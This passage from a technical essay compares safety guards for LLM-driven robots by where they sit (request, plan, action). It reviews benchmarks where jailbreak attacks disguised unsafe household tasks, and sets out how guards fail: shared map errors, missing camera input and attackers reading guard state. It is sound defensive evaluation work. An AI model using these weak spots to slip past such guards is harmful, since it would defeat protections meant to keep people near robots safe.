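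The guard also has to be equally strict in both places. If it stops 3% of harmless tasks in one layer and 20% in the other, the second placement may prevent more harm only because the guard is stricter there. The designer should adjust the thresholds until the false-alarm rates match before comparing the harm.

The safe and unsafe tasks should be as alike as possible. Huang, Karthick and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, point out that a command to move forward may be safe in open space and catastrophic near a person. Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJailBench*, pair each harmful goal with a harmless one in the same scene, such as smashing a water bottle versus putting it in a drawer. The test set in *EMBGuard* (2026) also varies the scene. Watering a plant is dangerous if there is a power strip underneath but otherwise harmless, so a guard can't score well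 by flagging every task that involves water.

For software agents, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) first confirms that each guard refuses an action it must deny, then replays the same fixed actions against eight guard placements with no model in the loop.

The test needs to measure the harm done, the harmless tasks stopped, the tasks completed, and the delay. Harm counts if it happened, whether or not the monitor raised an alarm, because an alarm can come too late to prevent it. Delay is the time each check takes, including the slowest checks.

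### The October 2026 benchmark

The closest published test for robots is *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which tested household agents on 300 unsafe and 300 safe tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor rooms. It disguised the unsafe requests with five published attacks. Three reword or reframe a request by a fixed recipe, and two search automatically for wording that works. Without a guard, 47.74% of the unsafe tasks ended in harm when GPT-4o wrote the plans, and 41.91% when DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

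They tested six guards:

- Llama Guard 3 Vision is a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. It ran before planning or on the finished plan.
- EMBGuard is a small vision-language model trained on household hazards. It ran in the same two places.
- MADRA has several language models debate whether a request is safe, while another model scores their arguments. It ran before planning.
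- RoboGuard uses a language model to turn general safety rules into temporal logic about the objects on the robot's map. A program then checks the plan against them.
- AgentSpec checks each action against fixed rules.
- RoboSafe has a language model write a short program to check each action.

### The same guard in two places

Only Llama Guard and EMBGuard ran in more than one place, so only their results isolate the effect of placement. The table shows the share of unsafe tasks that ended in harm when the guards received only text. The "worst attack" is whichever of the five attacks caused the most harm in that placement.

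| Guard and planner | Average, before planning | Average, on the plan | Worst attack, before planning | Worst attack, on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, GPT-4o | 20.10% | 21.18% | 32.67% | 23.99% |
| EMBGuard, GPT-4o | 19.72% | 19.62% | 35.35% | 22.82% |
| Llama Guard, DeepSeek | 17.69% | 20.17% | 28.00% | 23.88% |
| EMBGuard, DeepSeek | 17.47% | 18.21% | 31.34% | 19.67% |

On average, moving the guard made almost no difference to harm. Each GPT-4o average covers about 1,500 runs, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 3 percentage points.

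The averages don't show how much the results vary between attacks. With GPT-4o, Llama Guard missed 15% to 67% of the unsafe tasks when it checked the request before planning, depending on the attack, and 41% to 48% when it checked the plan. The range is narrower for the plan probably because a disguise changes the request much more than it changes the steps the planner writes down. An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the worst-attack columns matter more than the averages for an agent that strangers can talk to. Checking the plan does better in those columns, although the gap for Llama Guard with DeepSeek is small enough to be chance.

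The monitors also stopped more safe tasks when they checked the plan than when they ran before planning. With GPT-4o as the planner, Llama Guard stopped 2.68% of safe tasks before planning and 21.67% on the plan. With DeepSeek, Llama Guard's share rose from 2.68% to 18.39% and EMBGuard's from 18.06% to 26.76%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. If a designer relaxed Llama Guard on the plan until it stopped only 2.68% of safe tasks, the average harm would probably rise well above 21%.

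Checking the plan also delays intervention. Llama Guard's interventions before planning took effect within 2–6% of the time an unguarded agent needed for the same tasks. When it checked the plan, they took 30–88% of that time because the planner had to finish first. If the agent hasn't started moving, the delay only loses time.

The benchmark's safe tasks contained none of the attack wording used to disguise dangerous requests, so the results may overstate how well the guards that ran before planning worked. Such a guard could learn to detect the wording rather than the danger, and would then block harmless requests phrased the same way. Adding attack wording to the safe tasks would show how often this happens.

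### Two guards in the same place

RoboSafe and AgentSpec both check each action just before it happens, yet their results differed more from each other than any single guard's results differed between two placements. The table gives the GPT-4o results, again with text only.

| Guard | Place | Unsafe tasks on which it stepped in | Safe tasks stopped | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Before planning | 60.0% | 2.68% | 20.10% |
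| Llama Guard | On the plan | 55.6% | 21.67% | 21.18% |
| EMBGuard | On the plan | 62.0% | 31.10% | 19.62% |
| AgentSpec | On each action | 19.5% | 3.36% | 35.55% |
| RoboSafe | On each action | 92.8% | 91.00% | 5.75% |

RoboSafe had the lowest harm rate in the benchmark, 5.75%, but it stopped safe tasks almost as often as unsafe ones. Stopping 91% of all tasks at random would have cut the harm rate to about 4.3%. Agents completed 64.77% of the safe tasks without a guard but only 11.33% with RoboSafe. They completed 63.76% with AgentSpec, because it rarely intervened. With DeepSeek, RoboSafe similarly intervened on 77% of unsafe tasks and 75% of safe ones.

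In this benchmark, a guard's method and strictness mattered far more than its layer. The two guards' harm rates differed by about 30 points within a single layer, while moving a guard between layers changed the average by at most 2.5 points.

The guard's input also mattered more. Giving Llama Guard the camera image along with the plan raised harm from 21.18% to 34.11% and lowered the share of safe tasks stopped from 21.67% to 11.71%. As with Claude Code's classifier, the model may have used the extra information badly, or it may have become more lenient. Comparing both versions at the same false-alarm rate would show which explanation is right.

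### The same guard, tested by different people

The developers of four of these guards had reported much better results.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that a simulated robot carried out under attack from 92.3% to 2.3%, with no loss on safe tasks. The guard also stopped every attack on a real wheeled robot. In the October benchmark, 23.85% of unsafe tasks still ended in harm with RoboGuard and GPT-4o. When Yeke and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a newer planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the system accepted every safe goal, and the share of attacks that failed rose from 83% to 84.25% on one set of scenes and from 52.5% to 65% on another. RoboGuard's software sometimes dropped words such as "violently" when translating a request into a plan, which also removed the danger.

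RoboGuard's benchmark figures also show why a test should count harm rather than interventions. The guard intervened on only 18% of the unsafe tasks. Even if all of those would have ended in harm, stopping them would have lowered the harm rate from 47.74% to only about 30%, yet the measured rate fell to 23.85%. RoboGuard can have a plan rewritten instead of stopping the task, and the benchmark may have counted some of these rewrites as no intervention.

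AgentSpec's results vary the most. In *AgentSpec* (2025), people wrote rules for the hazards in an earlier version of the same kind of household test, and harm fell to 0% in all ten categories, while safe-task success dropped only from 58.62% to 54.26%. In *RoboSafe* (2025), between 61% and 74% of unsafe tasks still succeeded with AgentSpec, even without an attack. The October figure of 35.55% lies between these results. Because a rule-based guard depends on its rules, a test of AgentSpec mostly measures how well those rules were written.

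In its developers' tests, RoboSafe completed 89% of safe tasks on average and held harm to about 5%. In the October benchmark, which used the same simulator and family of tasks, it completed 11.33%. The original guard identifies objects in the camera image, while Wang and colleagues list their version as text-only, which may explain the difference.

*MADRA* (2025) reports that debates rejected over 90% of unsafe tasks in many configurations. In AI2-THOR, they also rejected 5% to 29.6% of safe tasks, depending on which models took part. In the October benchmark, harm with MADRA was 13.41% when GPT-4o planned and 24.60% when DeepSeek did. This difference is odd because MADRA checks the request before any planning. Under one fixed-template attack, MADRA missed 30% of the requests in the GPT-4o runs and 61% in the DeepSeek runs, whereas Llama Guard missed 38% in both. Something other than the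 planner, such as MADRA's own models, may have changed between the runs.

Results differ more between testers than between layers, so a designer can't choose a layer by comparing guards on results reported by their own developers.

### How long the guards took

Wang and colleagues also measured the average time each guard added to a safe task, leaving out the planner and the simulator.

| Guard | Average time per task |
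|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 0.00 s |
| Llama Guard and EMBGuard, all versions | 0.12–0.60 s |
| RoboGuard | 7.59 s |
| MADRA | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | 22.81 s |

AgentSpec only compares text and object states, which took about 1.11 milliseconds in its developers' own test. RoboGuard and RoboSafe also apply rules, but each needs a language model to write them first.

These are totals for a whole task, so RoboSafe's 22.81 seconds is the sum of many checks. To work out a stopping distance, a designer needs to know how long one check takes and how long the slowest check takes. The benchmark gives neither. *RoboSafe* reports 0.15 seconds for a check and an action together, compared with 0.13 seconds for the action alone. A vision-language model can hardly answer in the extra 0.02 seconds, so the 0.15-second figure probably leaves out the time the model takes to answer.

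Total running time is an even less reliable guide, because a guard that stops a task also shortens it. With EMBGuard before planning, safe tasks took 0.96 times as long as with no guard, but the guard did not make the agent faster.

### What the benchmark can't settle

The benchmark moved two guards between the request and the plan but none to or from the action layer, although that choice matters most for a moving robot. EMBGuard is also poorly suited to this comparison because it was built to judge a picture together with a proposed action. On real photographs, its larger version judged only 54.3% of cases correctly, little better than chance. A more accurate guard might gain more from seeing the plan.

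Both planners are now old, and a newer one may refuse more requests itself or write plans that are easier to check. The attackers also targeted the planner and did not try to fool the guard. Ravichandran and colleagues found that attacks on RoboGuard succeeded 5.2% of the time when the attacker could read the guard's internal state, up from 2.3%.

The most serious gap for the cart is that the simulator records whether a task ended in harm but doesn't test whether a late verdict causes a crash. RoboSafe therefore gets full credit for a correct verdict however long it takes, even though a real cart could have hit someone before the verdict arrived.

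### A placement test for the cart

The designer needs a simulator in which people keep walking and the cart keeps rolling while a guard runs. The designer can then repeat the most informative cases on the real cart, with a soft dummy in a fenced aisle and a separate emergency stop.

Delay is the simplest thing to vary. The collision guard brakes at 0.88 m, before any margin for sensor error is added, and the cart needs about 0.83 m to stop from a steady 1.5 m/s. The spare 5 cm allows about 0.04 seconds of added delay. If the designer adds 0.1 seconds, the cart should hit a standing dummy at about 0.5 m/s. If it hits the dummy with less than 0.04 seconds of added delay, the brakes or the sensors are slower than the calculation assumes. If the dummy moves towards the cart at walking pace, each extra 0.1 seconds of delay closes the gap by 31 cm instead of 15.

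The same test on the notice reader should give the opposite result. The cart waits in a safe state until this model answers, so a 30-second delay, or no answer, should delay deliveries but not send the cart into a closed zone. If harm rises with the delay, the waiting state isn't safe.

The designer should also slow several guards down at once, because a hot processor delays everything that runs on it.

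| Fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The scanner keeps repeating its last reading | The reading expires and the cart stops |
| The scanner misses a low pallet | The contact bumper stops the cart |
| The load flag is missing | The cart stays away from the welding station |
| The map shows the welders in their old bay | The check of the welders' record before the trip corrects the map |
| The connection fails halfway through a trip | Known zones stay closed, and the cart sends no door request |
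| The connection fails while the model reads a notice | The timeout sends the cart down the side aisle |

Some of these faults will defeat more than one guard. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard fails if the robot's map of the world is badly wrong, and the cart's plan check and zone boundaries both depend on the same map. If the record of the welders' position is out of date as well, both guards will allow a route past the welders. *EMBGuard* can't detect a lit stove outside the camera's view, wherever the designer puts the check.

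Finally, the designer removes one guard at a time and repeats the runs. Ravichandran and colleagues tested part of RoboGuard this way. When they removed step-by-step reasoning from its language model, the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. If removing a guard changes nothing, the guard may be useless, the tests may not include the hazard it is meant to prevent, or another guard may prevent the same hazard. Suppose the plan check and the fast guard each keep the cart out of closed zones. Removing either one has no effect, so both look unnecessary, but removing both would show that at least one is needed.

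### When to move a guard

The solvent rule suits a placement test because the designer can enforce exactly the same rule on the plan or in the fast layer. The designer runs the same trips with only the plan check, only the fast check, and both checks. The cargo is solvent on half the trips and water on the other half.

With only the plan check, the cart may pass the welders if a pallet forces it onto a new route. The fast check alone should stop the cart at the boundary around the welding station, but a badly planned delivery would then leave a drum of solvent in the aisle. The fast check will probably prevent more harm and the plan check will probably save more deliveries, which would justify keeping both. If just as many deliveries succeeded without the plan check, even when the planner made mistakes, the designer could drop it.

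Since both placements face the same trips, only the trips with different outcomes help choose between them. Suppose 12 trips end in harm only with the guard in its old place, and two only with it in the new place. If the placements were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. The designer should also run each placement twice, because a planner's answers vary and a block changes what it proposes next.

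The designer should decide before the test what result would justify moving the guard. For the cart, a reasonable standard is that, at the same false-alarm rate, the new placement results in less harm overall and no more harm from any single hazard, and that the guard's slowest answers still arrive in time with the faults switched on. A guard moved to a slower layer must also pass with its delay set to the full timeout. A guard moved to a faster layer must also pass on cases that depend on facts it can no longer access.

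A single combined score can't replace these conditions. Wang and colleagues rank their guards by the average of five measures, including speed and tasks completed, and RoboSafe comes last although it allowed the least harm. That may be fair for RoboSafe, but for the cart the same averaging would let fast deliveries offset an injury to a worker.

If the two placements come out equal, the guard should stay where it is, because moving it would mean repeating its proof and its timing measurements.
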